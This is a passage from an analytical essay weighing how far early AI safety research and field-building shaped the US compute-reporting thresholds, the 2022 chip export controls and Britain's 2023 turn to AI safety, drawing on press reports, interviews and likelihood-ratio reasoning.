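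RAND's counterfactual influence depends on whether it proposed the reporting duties or wrote up what officials had already decided to do. The researcher who spoke to Politico believed that RAND had gone beyond technical help, and described it as the "initial recommender for key provisions" in a passage quoted by Liberty Nation, a conservative opinion site. This is one person's judgement, and dated drafts would be much stronger evidence. Biden's presidential papers will not be open to freedom-of-information requests until January 2030, five years after he left office, but the Commerce Department, which had to carry out the reporting rules, may hold earlier drafts that people can request now.

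The connection to the early work is partly financial. Open Philanthropy, which had supported FHI and CSET, gave RAND about $16 million in 2023. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records $10.5 million of this as an October gift, to be spent at Matheny's discretion. The order was issued the same month, so that gift can hardly have paid for much of the drafting. The remaining $5.5 million or so is more likely to have helped pay for it.

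Another possible route ran through the White House. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes documents showing that Matheny, while working there, brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET to help with AI policy. Buchanan says he answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

### The research behind the number

In July 2023, less than four months before the order, Markus Anderljung of GovAI and 23 co-authors published *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper on how governments might regulate the most capable models. They gave 10<sup>26</sup> operations as an example threshold in an appendix on how to define such models. Brundage and Avin were among the co-authors.

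An earlier step was *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report led by OpenAI on how developers could prove that they were keeping their promises. It was prepared in 2019 but published in April 2020, so only the preparation counts as early work. Brundage led the work, and Avin, Anderljung and Jade Leung, who also helped write the 2023 paper, took part. The report recommended that AI laboratories measure in great detail the computing power used in a single project, and report what they learned. It also recommended outside audits and the reporting of AI incidents, both of which now have counterparts in American state laws. A University of Oxford case study cites a statement by OpenAI that it would adopt several of the recommendations, but does not identify which.

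The idea of controlling AI through computing power had appeared in several places by 2018. In the appendix to the malicious-use report, Brundage and colleagues compared monitoring computing hardware to monitoring nuclear weapons materials. They suggested a public or partly public database of the world's computing resources, and mentioned that governments might one day limit how people used the hardware. They also asked whether games consoles should count, and whether some other input to AI would be easier to monitor. Tim Hwang, who had attended the Oxford workshop while at Google, published a paper in March 2018 on how computing hardware affects who can build AI and how governments might steer it.

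That August, FHI published Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*. Dafoe listed computing power among the inputs to AI progress that researchers should study, and asked how countries could verify that others were keeping an agreement on AI. Sandberg counts writing research agendas as part of field-building, and this one was more a guide for new researchers than a proposal to governments.

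None of these 2018 authors proposed that companies report training runs above a certain size to the government. They were mostly interested in where the hardware was and who controlled it. The table lists the links from latest to earliest.

| Link | What connects the two | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order to SB 53 | Same number and same awkward phrase | Documented |
| RAND to the order's reporting duties | RAND's own account and press reports | Documented in general, but not for the number |
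| 2023 paper to the order | Same number, less than four months apart | Inferred from the match |
| 2020 report to the 2023 paper | Anderljung, Avin, Brundage and Leung | Inferred from shared authors |
| 2018 writing to the 2020 report | Avin, Brundage and Dafoe | Inferred from shared authors |
| Any of this research to the EU's threshold | Same unit, different number | Inferred, with the least support |

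Shared authors show that the same people kept working on the subject, but not that officials learned of it from them. Gaps in the published record are also only weak evidence against influence. *Advanced AI governance*, a literature review, lists rules on the inputs to AI among the field's standard proposals, but warns that much of the important work is unpublished. Someone at FHI could have sent the idea to Washington in a private memo that outsiders cannot find.

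### Would officials have chosen computation anyway?

The main rival explanation is that officials needed something they could measure, and that computation was the obvious choice. In July 2023 the White House had persuaded leading companies to make voluntary safety commitments for models more powerful than the best then available, and GPT-4 was one of several existing models named for comparison. A list of products would not have worked for long in a compulsory rule, so officials needed a general test, and they had only a few months to find one.

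Computation has practical advantages for this purpose. A developer can estimate it before training begins, but can't count a model's users until after release. A rule based on computation also spares most universities and small companies, because very large training runs are expensive. Officials had no agreed test of dangerous abilities to use instead.

They also had a precedent in the American export rules of the 1990s, which classified computers by how many millions of theoretical operations they could perform each second. Those rules measured a machine's speed, whereas the order's threshold measures the total computation used to train a model. AI developers were already using the second measure. In May 2018, *AI and Compute*, an analysis by Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI, compared well-known models by total training computation and found that the largest training runs were doubling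 in size about every three and a half months. An official who asked any leading laboratory how to rank models by size would probably have been told to use this measure.

The number itself is not very distinctive. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train GPT-4. An official who wanted a round number just above the best existing models would have chosen 10<sup>26</sup>, and one who wanted to include GPT-4 would have chosen 10<sup>25</sup>, as the EU did. If the probability of choosing 10<sup>26</sup> was 0.8 for drafters who had used the 2023 paper and 0.5 for drafters who had not, the likelihood ratio is only 1.6, so the matching number is weak evidence that the drafters used the paper.

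But the rules could have used a measurable trigger other than computation. SB 1047 combined a compute threshold with a cost threshold of $100 million, and SB 53 applies its strictest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. EU law on online platforms uses the number of users. Officials who knew less about AI might have chosen a revenue threshold or listed specific companies. So the early work may well have made a compute threshold somewhat more likely, mainly because people who had spent years on the subject were available when the White House wanted a detailed order quickly. The evidence for this is RAND's role in 2023 and the careers of the people involved, and it does not depend on any official having read the 2018 reports.

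The argument is weaker for Europe, where no source comparable to the reporting on RAND identifies who proposed the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold. EU negotiators agreed on it in December 2023, after Biden had signed the American order, so they could have copied the method from it and changed the number.

### The thresholds in December 2026

The American threshold lapsed with the executive order in January 2025. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but never completed it. The Californian and European thresholds are in force, which puts them on the top rung of the ladder.

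The rules may no longer pick out the right models. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that these included models that set new performance records, and that Kaplan credited rapid improvements in algorithms. backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the figures cover the later stages of training as well as the first. Another user replied that because the disclosure covers only "most" of the models, Anthropic's largest, such as Mythos, could have used more.

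A model below the threshold is not a frontier model under SB 53, however capable it is. If Anthropic has trained at least one model above the threshold, it must still publish a safety framework, because that duty applies to the company. But the law's requirement to report publicly on each new frontier model would not cover models below it.

Improvements in algorithms can compound quickly. If the computation needed for a given level of ability fell by two thirds every year, matching a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train in late 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> three years later, which is below even the European threshold.

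Other critics think the thresholds are too low. In October 2026 David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, attacked a draft federal bill written by Anthropic that would set the threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his objection that the bill would eventually cover far smaller start-ups. By late November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he was estimating the leading models at around 10<sup>27</sup> FLOPs, a hundred times the proposed threshold. This estimate is hard to reconcile with most of Anthropic's models, though it could be true of the largest ones from other companies.

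The alternatives have problems too. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responds to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist to base limits partly on how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Three successive Claude models had almost the same score on that measure but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of overall ability, because later training had improved them. Kaplan would combine tests of the finished model with other evidence, including how much of a company's AI research its models are doing. That would be much harder to write into a law than a single number.

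California's SB 53 instructs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting in 2027. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects the state's choices in carrying out the law to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

The thresholds' faults don't show whether early work helped to produce them, but a funder who concludes that it did still has to ask whether the thresholds did any good. If a threshold gave regulators useful information for three years and then went out of date, the early work's influence had limited value. If it leads regulators to overlook a dangerous model because the developer trained it efficiently, that influence may have done harm.

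## Georgetown's security centre and the chip export controls

On 7 October 2022, almost eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the US Commerce Department in effect barred the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. ChatGPT's release, the main rival explanation for the other later policies, therefore can't have caused this one. Several officials who planned the controls came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the research centre that Georgetown University opened in January 2019 with funding from Open Philanthropy. But there are other strong rival explanations for the controls, because Washington had been restricting China's access to chips since before CSET existed.

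### What the grant was for

Open Philanthropy filed its $55 million grant to CSET under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) explains that the funder expected growing demands for government action on AI and wanted officials to have good technical advice when they came. CSET would also train people for government jobs. The funder did not mention export controls.

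Open Philanthropy was also wary of the thinking that later lay behind the export controls. It agreed with Richard Danzig, a former navy secretary, that national security officials were often too focused on technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents. It thought that a "single-minded pursuit" of superiority could make accidents and arms races much more likely. It worried, too, that CSET might lead to regulation too early.

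Much of the case for the grant rested on Jason Matheny, CSET's first director, and Open Philanthropy said it would have to reconsider its support if he left. Matheny moved to the White House in March 2021. That August, Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $38.92 million, bringing the total of its three grants to about $102 million.

The founding of CSET counts as early AI safety work because of Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding it. Other donors with similar concerns saw it the same way. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, recommended CSET as one of four organisations for safeguarding the long-term future, according to EA Forum's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. But a CSET paper was not necessarily about AI safety, because most of the founding staff came from intelligence, defence or cybersecurity, and not all of the money came from Open Philanthropy.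 Ben Buchanan, a scholar of cybersecurity, ran a programme that had $2 million from another donor, as Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* (2019) records. Two of the founding staff also had ties to AI safety: Matheny, a former intelligence official who had earlier worked at FHI, and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy and been an affiliate of FHI's governance centre.

### The advice on chips and tools

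Chip factories depend on specialised machines, and a handful of companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan make the best ones. A government that controls those machines can hold back another country's chip industry. CSET's researchers took up this idea early. Saif Khan wrote a memo in December 2019 on preserving the American and allied lead in AI chips. Carrick Flynn, formerly of FHI's governance centre, published recommendations on export controls for AI in February 2020. That September, Matheny urged a congressional committee to support controls on chipmaking equipment, coordinated with allies.

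In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, a CSET brief from January 2021, Khan recommended limiting China's access to chipmaking inputs while keeping the country dependent on the United States and its allies for advanced chips. Democracies could then ensure that the technology was "developed and deployed safely and ethically". Khan made a similar case to the Senate in March 2021.

Only the December 2019 memo falls within the early period. The other papers are at most effects of early work, since CSET might not have existed without the 2019 grant.

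The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, gave similar advice. Matheny was a member, so its advice was not independent of CSET's. In its *Blueprint for Action* (2021), the commission made high-end chipmaking equipment the main target for export controls and wanted the Netherlands and Japan to refuse sales too. But it warned that sweeping controls on general-use chips could substantially damage American industry. For high-end AI chips, it proposed only reporting requirements and a rule against their use in mass surveillance.

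Khan's brief and the commission's report both pointed towards restricting chipmaking machines while continuing to sell China most chips. The October 2022 rule restricted both the machines and the best AI chips. The published advice therefore matches the controls on machines much better than the controls on chips.

### How the decision was made

The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. By 2021 Matheny, Khan, Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra had all moved from CSET into the administration. Chhabra ran the technology team at the National Security Council, the president's staff for foreign and defence policy. Chris McGuire, who had led research at the security commission, also joined the administration. Flynn did not, and later ran unsuccessfully for Congress.

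The newcomers had instructions to work on controls for chipmaking equipment as early as the presidential transition, and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, backed them, so they did not have to persuade a reluctant White House to begin. The interviews don't settle whether the administration hired them to carry out a policy it already wanted, or wanted the policy because of their papers from 2019 and 2020.

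The Carnegie Endowment (2026) interviewed 33 former officials for a study of Biden's China policy. It reports that cabinet-level officials approved the technology team's strategy in the summer of 2021 and that a first plan for the controls was ready by the end of that year. Chhabra and McGuire led the search for weak points in China's supply chain and for legal powers to exploit them.

The Treasury resisted the controls because its officials expected China to catch up anyway, and thought that keeping China dependent on American technology would give Washington more leverage, including in negotiations over AI. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, tended to agree. President Biden sided with the security officials, but the dispute slowed work on the controls, as did talks with the Dutch and Japanese governments.

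Two outside events then made the rule more urgent. Nvidia was about to begin full production of the H100, its most powerful chip. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and China responded with large military exercises. Later that month the administration privately told Nvidia that the company would need licences to sell its best chips to China, and the full rule followed in October.

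These two accounts are not fully independent, since the Carnegie study thanks Chhabra and McGuire for their help and cites The Wire China in its notes. The study also warns that interviewees may have exaggerated their own importance. The best testimony comes from people with less reason to flatter CSET. A former Commerce official, whose department had resisted the tougher options, told The Wire China that Chhabra knew exactly what to do from the first day. Gregory Allen, a former Defense Department official at CSIS, called CSET and the commission the two most influential outside institutions on the subject.

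In its annual letter for 2022, CSET said it had "actively contributed to export control discussions", but did not claim to have produced the October rule. It also said that in July it had shared lessons from the satellite industry, where acting without allies had damaged American competitiveness. The administration issued the October rule without its allies three months later, so CSET's former staff in government and its remaining researchers may by then have disagreed about acting alone.

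### What Washington had already done

The main parts of the October rule had precedents, some of them older than CSET. In 2015 the Obama administration blocked Intel from selling high-end chips to Chinese military supercomputing centres. Fortune's *Why China Poses a Threat to the U.S. Semiconductor Market* (2017) reported that in January 2017 a presidential science panel recommended defending America's dominance in high-end chips against China. The table shows later measures that set precedents for other parts of the rule.

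| Year | American action | Piece of the 2022 rule it anticipated |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Blocks Intel's sales to military supercomputing centres | Limits on high-end chips |
| 2018 | Persuades the Dutch government not to license sales of ASML's most advanced machines | Limits on chipmaking tools |
| 2019 | Puts the Chinese company Huawei on a trade blacklist | Limits on a leading commercial buyer |
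| 2020 | Stops foreign factories that use American technology from supplying Huawei | Control over chips made abroad |

In *Biden’s Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet*, Sheehan (2022) describes how each of these controls led to the next. Huawei could still buy chips from factories in Taiwan and South Korea, so officials extended the ban to foreign factories. That worked only while China couldn't make advanced chips itself, so officials also turned to chipmaking machines. This sequence could have led to something like the October rule even if nobody had written a think-tank paper. Khan had noticed the trend too, writing in CSET's *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* that the United States was "now tightening" its controls.

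McGuire told The Wire China that the analysts had found a weak point in the supply chain, and that the Trump administration had shown that the government had legal tools to exploit it.

Sullivan supplied a third element, a more ambitious goal. According to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, American policy had for years been to stay two generations of chip technology ahead of China. In September 2022 Sullivan said this was no longer enough and that the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible". Unlike anyone at CSET, he also had the authority to take the plan to the president.

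Russia's invasion of Ukraine is a weaker alternative explanation for the controls. A New York Times article of October 2022, republished by the NZ Herald, describes the effort against China as gaining momentum while the United States tested its economic weapons on Russia. But the first plan for China existed before the invasion. The Wire China reports that Sullivan asked at a Christmas party in 2021 why the government should not use on Russia what it was preparing for China. The war may have made the controls easier to adopt, but it didn't inspire them.

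That article, based on two dozen interviews, emphasises Chinese weapons and codebreaking and does not mention CSET. The omission is only weak evidence against CSET's influence, because officials explaining a new policy usually talk about the threat and not about where their staff used to work.

### Jacobin's case

*Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, made the best-known case that AI safety advocates were behind the controls. It argued that longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, were "key players" in Biden's decision. The evidence was mostly public: Matheny's and Flynn's time at FHI, the papers and testimony on chips, and the moves into the White House. Later accounts from officials have confirmed much of this.

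The Jacobin article wrongly attributes the advice to stay at least two generations ahead of China to a 2019 report by the security commission. The commission set out that goal in its final report of March 2021. It had published an interim report in 2019, which may explain the error. The advice therefore came 19 months before the rule rather than three years before it, and does not count as policy work from before 2020.

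The advice is also poor evidence of influence. Two generations was already the traditional goal, and Sullivan announced that the administration was abandoning it. An assessor who counted the phrase's appearance in both places as adopted wording would be treating a goal the administration rejected as one it accepted.

The career of Kevin Wolf, another of Jacobin's main examples, supports a rival explanation, because people like him knew how to restrict technology long before anyone funded CSET. Wolf was the Commerce Department's senior official for export controls from 2010 to 2017. He joined CSET in February 2022, after officials had drafted the first plan.

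The 2023 article ended by allowing that the policy might not be the direct product of longtermist institutions. Nine months later, in Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024), the same writer said the controls gave "every indication of being carefully directed" by CSET. That claim goes well beyond the evidence, because CSET's published advice on chips differed from the policy, and officials senior to its former staff decided when to act and how far to go.

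### The personnel documents

In April 2026, the Washington Examiner published documents from a freedom-of-information request. They show that Matheny hired Buchanan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets the government borrow specialists from universities. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, but the government reimbursed it every month, so the public, not Open Philanthropy, ultimately paid for this work.

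Buchanan replied that he answered only to the president and senior White House staff, that he had complied with all the legal and ethics rules, and that both Biden and Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. His reply and the documents can both be accurate, because a personnel file can show who hired someone and on what terms, but not who persuaded whom. The newspaper itself points out that donors often support people who already agree with them.

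It also notes a possible financial motive. Dustin Moskovitz, who with Cari Tuna provides most of Open Philanthropy's money, invested in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021, and Anthropic later lobbied to keep the chip controls. Khan and Flynn wrote their first papers on the subject before Anthropic existed, so the investment can't have prompted the advice in them, but it is a fair reason to examine later support for the policy more closely.

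### The two tests

American officials were already pressing the Dutch about ASML's machines in 2018, before CSET opened. CSET therefore could not have given Washington the idea of denying China chipmaking tools.

The dates are consistent with a more modest claim, that CSET's people helped turn scattered measures into a single policy for the whole of China. Khan and Matheny had published or testified on chips before the transition, and both were in government before officials approved the strategy. But the dates would look the same if Sullivan had already chosen the policy and recruited people to carry it out, so the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is close to 1.

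A smoking gun would be an unusual detail that appears in CSET's or the commission's work and then in the rule. One candidate is the commission's proposal to restrict machines that could make chips at "the 16nm node and below", a label for a generation of chip technology. In practice, the October rule restricted equipment for making nearly all processor chips at that level or better. But the industry changed its transistor design at about that point, so it was a natural place to draw a line. If drafters who relied on the commission had a 70% chance of choosing it and other drafters had a 40% chance, the likelihood ratio is 1.75, or about 2.4 decibels. That is roughly as weak as the evidence from the matching compute threshold in Executive Order 14110.

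No conclusive evidence has turned up in the text. The testimony about Chhabra and McGuire is much stronger, and makes it very likely that they contributed a great deal. But McGuire came from the State Department and the commission, not from CSET, and security officials already respected Matheny when Open Philanthropy made its grant, so what these people contributed can't automatically be credited to the centre.

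The 2021 strategy paper and the successive drafts of the rule would be the best new evidence. They could show whether the ban on AI chips began with CSET's former staff, the Pentagon or Sullivan, and whether anyone cited CSET's research to answer the Treasury. The Commerce Department should have copies of at least the later drafts.

### The controls after 2022

The value of the early start depends partly on how well the first rule worked. It applied to chips that were very powerful and also exchanged data with other chips very quickly, a combination that matters for training large AI models. Nvidia responded by making two versions with slower connections, the A800 and H800, which it could legally sell to China. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes how the Commerce Department banned them in October 2023 by dropping the connection-speed test and lowering the limit on processing power. In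 December 2024 the department restricted the fast memory that AI chips need and extended its control over foreign-made equipment.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration added the "AI diffusion" rule, a system for controlling sales of AI chips around the world. The Trump administration rescinded that rule in May, but the October 2022 controls remained. The Washington Examiner writes that the administration rescinded "the rule restricting chip exports", which could give the impression that the 2022 controls had gone too.

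The Trump administration has weakened the export controls in other ways. In August 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H20, a less powerful chip that it had banned earlier that year, in return for 15% of the revenue. That December Trump said Nvidia could also sell the much more capable H200 to approved Chinese customers, for a 25% share. The H200 is well above the limits of the 2022 rule, so this concession weakened the policy's central restriction.

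The administration has been firmer on chipmaking tools, the part of the controls closest to CSET's advice. In August 2025 it tightened the rules for sending equipment to foreign companies' factories in China, but Ball (2025), who had been a lead writer of Trump's AI Action Plan, told Congress that November that "large gaps" remained. Ball also traced official concern about this equipment to Trump in 2019, which again makes CSET look less essential.

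The export controls on chipmaking tools have reached the top rung of the ladder. The controls on AI chips also reached it but have since partly slipped back, and the diffusion rule lasted about four months.

### Existence, timing and content

The United States would very probably have imposed wide controls on chipmaking tools without CSET. The first Trump administration had begun to, Republicans in Congress wanted more, and the commission would still have recommended them. A ban on selling advanced AI chips to all of China is less certain, because it was a bigger step and the Treasury had a reasonable case against it. But once ChatGPT had shown what such chips could do, the pressure for some restriction would have been hard to resist.

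CSET's former staff arrived in government with their research already done, which probably saved months in 2021. The H100 and Taiwan had more influence on the exact date of the controls in October 2022. As a rough judgement, suppose there is a 40% chance that CSET made no difference to the timing, a 40% chance that it brought the controls forward by one year and a 20% chance that it brought them forward by two. On average, CSET would then have brought the controls forward by 9.6 months (0.4 × 12 + 0.2 × 24).

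Those months mattered less for the controls on chips than for those on chipmaking tools. Chinese companies could buy the A800 and H800 for most of the first year, so an earlier rule deprived them of much less computing power than officials had intended. Advanced factories take years to build and their machines need constant maintenance, so restricting tools earlier could do lasting damage, although Chinese companies had stockpiled equipment.

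CSET's influence is most plausible in the content of the controls. Former officials told the Carnegie Endowment that the technology team expected AI to improve very quickly as computing power grew, so that small restrictions early on would have large effects later. Few people in government thought this way in 2021. The interviews took place in 2025, when the idea was common in Washington, so the officials may have remembered their earlier reasoning as clearer than it was. But the rule supports their account, because its drafters set the limits to catch chips for large data centres and spare those in games consoles. That choice makes most sense if they were worried about the training of large AI models.

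Without CSET, officials might have aimed the controls more at military buyers and particular companies, as they had with Huawei. The whole-country ban on AI chips was the larger departure from past policy, and neither CSET nor the commission had clearly recommended it in public. If CSET affected the ban, it did so through what its former staff did in office. The case is therefore mainly a success for field-building rather than for any one paper.

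### Whether this was a success for AI safety

The administration justified the controls on national security grounds. Officials wanted to slow China's development of weapons, supercomputers and surveillance systems. The stated aim was not to reduce the risk of accidents with advanced AI.

The Japan Times (2023) reported that some defence and White House security staff also saw the controls as a form of arms control, because denying China chips might delay its AI weapons and give governments time to agree on rules, including rules for systems that could shut out their human operators. Ball doubts even the military explanation, and told The Wire China that the controls were really about economic competition.

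Someone worried about existential risk could defend the controls by arguing that a country with a comfortable lead can be careful without losing it. If only a few countries have large clusters of advanced chips, an agreement to limit training might also be easier to verify. The case against the controls is that they gave China a reason to build its own supply chain, outside American influence, and made cooperation on safety harder. Keeping China dependent, as the Treasury preferred, would have left Washington with something to bargain with.

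The policy is hard to count as a clear success by Open Philanthropy's own reasoning from 2019. The organization had warned against pursuing superiority for its own sake, but the administration went on to seek the largest lead it could get. A lead reduces the risks that worried Open Philanthropy only if developers use the extra time to make their systems safer, and the October rule did not require American developers to do so.

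## People and credibility in Britain's 2023 turn to AI safety

CSET's former staff had published advice on chips, which an assessor can compare with the rule they later worked on. In Britain, early work may have affected policy mainly through the people the government hired and through ideas that ministers no longer found ridiculous, and an assessor can't trace either influence by comparing texts in this way. In March 2023 the government published a white paper that promised light regulation of AI. By early November it had hosted the first AI Safety Summit and founded an institute to test advanced models for dangerous abilities.

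### From the white paper to Bletchley

ChatGPT's release did not change British policy at once. The white paper came out four months later, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) quotes the passage in which ministers called it "premature to take specific regulatory action" on foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots. The three researchers wrote this history for GovAI, FHI's offshoot, so they have an interest in the subject, though they say little about GovAI's own part in the events of 2023.

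In spring 2023, ministers promised the taskforce £100 million to build up British AI capabilities and spread the use of reliable models. Safety became its main purpose only in June.

Most of the evidence about what happened in between comes from interviews. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026), a New Statesman investigation, reports that Henry de Zoete, who had worked with Sam Altman in Silicon Valley, joined Downing Street as an adviser in 2022. De Zoete told Simon Case, the head of the civil service, that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had warned the White House that they did not fully understand what their own models were doing. He arranged the same briefing for the British government. In early 2023 Altman played Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, a convincing fake of Sunak's own voice. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind also briefed Sunak that year on whether AI threatened human existence.

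Dunn argues that AI companies captured Westminster, which gives him a reason to emphasise their access, and most of his sources are anonymous. Some of his dates are also imprecise. He writes that Geoffrey Hinton warned a Cabinet Office minister about superintelligence "shortly after" ChatGPT's launch, but Hinton didn't leave Google to speak freely about such risks until May 2023, so the meeting may have happened later than Dunn implies.

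The best-documented meeting took place on 24 May, when Sunak received Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) lists risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". In it, the government still defended the white paper. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) adds that Sunak surprised the visitors by raising the risks himself. According to two people who knew about the meeting, he asked why they had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement about extinction.

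The Center did not publish that statement until 30 May. The three executives may have signed it earlier and Sunak may have seen an advance copy, or TIME's sources may have merged two conversations. If Sunak had read the statement, its organisers helped to set the agenda; otherwise, the companies' own briefings better explain his questions.

Accounts also differ on who proposed the summit. TIME reports that Sunak invited the three executives to an event Britain was already planning, while Ritchie and colleagues report that the executives urged him that month to lead one. Ritchie and colleagues also point out that the House of Lords committee on AI had suggested holding a global summit in London by the end of 2019. FHI and CSER had given evidence to that committee. But the committee wanted the summit to discuss the ethical use of AI, and a five-year-old proposal for a meeting on a different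 subject is weak evidence of influence on the 2023 summit.

At the May meeting, each company agreed to let the government test its models before release. Sunak announced the deal in June as "early or priority access", before his staff had worked out what that meant. The government then asked for the models' weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained network and a company's most valuable property. The companies refused, and officials privately admitted that asking had been a mistake. The government would probably have known what access it needed if early advocates had supplied a finished plan for a testing body.

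In June Sunak also announced the summit and put Ian Hogarth in charge of the taskforce. Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, had warned against a race to build superhuman AI. He told TIME, in the article *Ian Hogarth*, that no state had invested more in AI safety.

Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* that, before the summit, Sunak pressed other countries to accept that AI could cause "catastrophic harm". The Bletchley Declaration refers to "serious, even catastrophic, harm". This counts as adopted wording on the ladder, but it came from the British government, and "catastrophic" is too common a word to link the declaration's wording to any earlier report.

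The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* credits the prime minister with concrete announcements that were not guaranteed beforehand, including an agreement on testing models and a regular scientific report on AI risks. Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) is less positive, because the US had shown little willingness to let Britain lead.

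Sunak had changed course on testing and diplomacy but not on regulation. In a speech shortly before the summit, he said that companies should not be "marking their own homework" and that Britain would not "rush to regulate". In February 2024 the government accepted that every country would eventually want binding rules for the most capable models, but it did not propose any.

### Why existential risk?

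Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, said Sunak focused the summit on existential risk to avoid duplicating work in other forums, such as the G7 (*World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit*, ITPro Today, 2023). Critics quoted in the same article saw an attempt to court technology companies while the economy was weak. Sunak was also unpopular, faced an election and led a country looking for a role after Brexit.

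Dragoș Tudorache, who helped to lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, thought that Sunak began seriously warning about AI only after FLI's letter of March 2023. Until then, he said, everyone in Britain had been "asleep at the wheel". He was defending a European law that Britain had chosen not to copy, but the dates support him. They equally support the view that the company briefings changed Sunak's mind, since those took place in the same months.

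These motives are compatible with a real contribution from early work. A prime minister looking for a subject no other leader had claimed still needed one that scientists and foreign governments would travel a long way to discuss. Raising existential risk from AI in 2014 would probably have made a British prime minister look foolish, but by May 2023 the heads of three leading companies were willing to discuss it in Downing Street.

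Some of that credibility came through the companies, which had older ties to the early organisations. Hassabis spoke at FHI's first conference on AI in January 2011, and Sandberg recalls that participants there received an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*. Amodei co-wrote the 2018 malicious-use report. So part of what Sunak heard from industry may have reflected years of contact with Oxford. But Hassabis had founded a company to build general AI before that conference, and could have worried about it without Bostrom's influence. A record of his views from before 2011 would be the most useful evidence here.

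Other routes into government had little to do with Oxford or Cambridge. *Matt Clifford* (Clarke, 2025), a profile for the Observer, describes a board meeting in summer 2022 at which the American investor Reid Hoffman, then a director of OpenAI, offered to show Clifford "something cool". Clifford, a venture capitalist, became Sunak's representative for the summit. Opponents of the safety agenda also had access. A former official told Dunn that Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, complained that the government was "putting people off AI".

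### The passage in the 2021 strategy

Tudorache's description is not quite fair to UK officials. The government's *National AI Strategy*, published in September 2021, fourteen months before ChatGPT, stated near the end that the government took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking but does not pursue what people want. The government promised to assess long-term risks across government, monitor AI progress more closely, and work with researchers and the security services to prevent catastrophes.

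Few people outside AI safety would have chosen the word "non-aligned" in 2021. Someone who knew the field almost certainly wrote or suggested the passage, and there are several candidates.

*Future Proof*, a 2021 report on resilience, had 11 authors, including Toby Ord, Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung, who were connected to FHI, and Haydn Belfield of CSER. Sandberg writes that the Paymaster General, a government minister, mentioned the report favourably in a speech. In the AI strategy, officials also left part of the work on emerging technologies to a forthcoming National Resilience Strategy, the kind of document that *Future Proof* was meant to influence. However, the report and the AI strategy appeared in the same year, and a draft of the AI strategy from before the report's publication could rule out the report as the source of this decision if the draft already included it.

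Another candidate is the AI Council, a group of outside experts that the government credited with "a key role" in the strategy. In the UK Government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), published that February, ministers had already pointed to the council's own Roadmap. A third candidate is someone inside the civil service. Sandberg says that several junior FHI researchers took temporary government posts to advise on technology policy, but he gives no names, dates or departments. If one of them drafted the passage, its origin would resemble that of the paragraph on self-improving AI in the 2016 American research plan, which may also have depended on one official's career.

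The passage had little effect at first, whoever wrote it. The white paper that the government had promised for early 2022 came out more than a year late. In a July 2022 policy paper, officials asked regulators to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". One of Dunn's sources complained that the Office for AI, which was supposed to coordinate the work on long-term risks, published nothing in 2023.

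Between September 2021 and November 2022, the network had contacts in government and a sentence in official policy but no public alarm to exploit, and ministers did almost nothing visible about advanced AI. They acted within months of ChatGPT and the company briefings, which suggests that the network was not enough on its own. It is harder to judge whether the alarm would have been enough without the network, because no comparable country lacked only the network. Besides FHI and CSER, Britain had DeepMind and a prime minister with an unusual interest in technology.

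### The network and its critics

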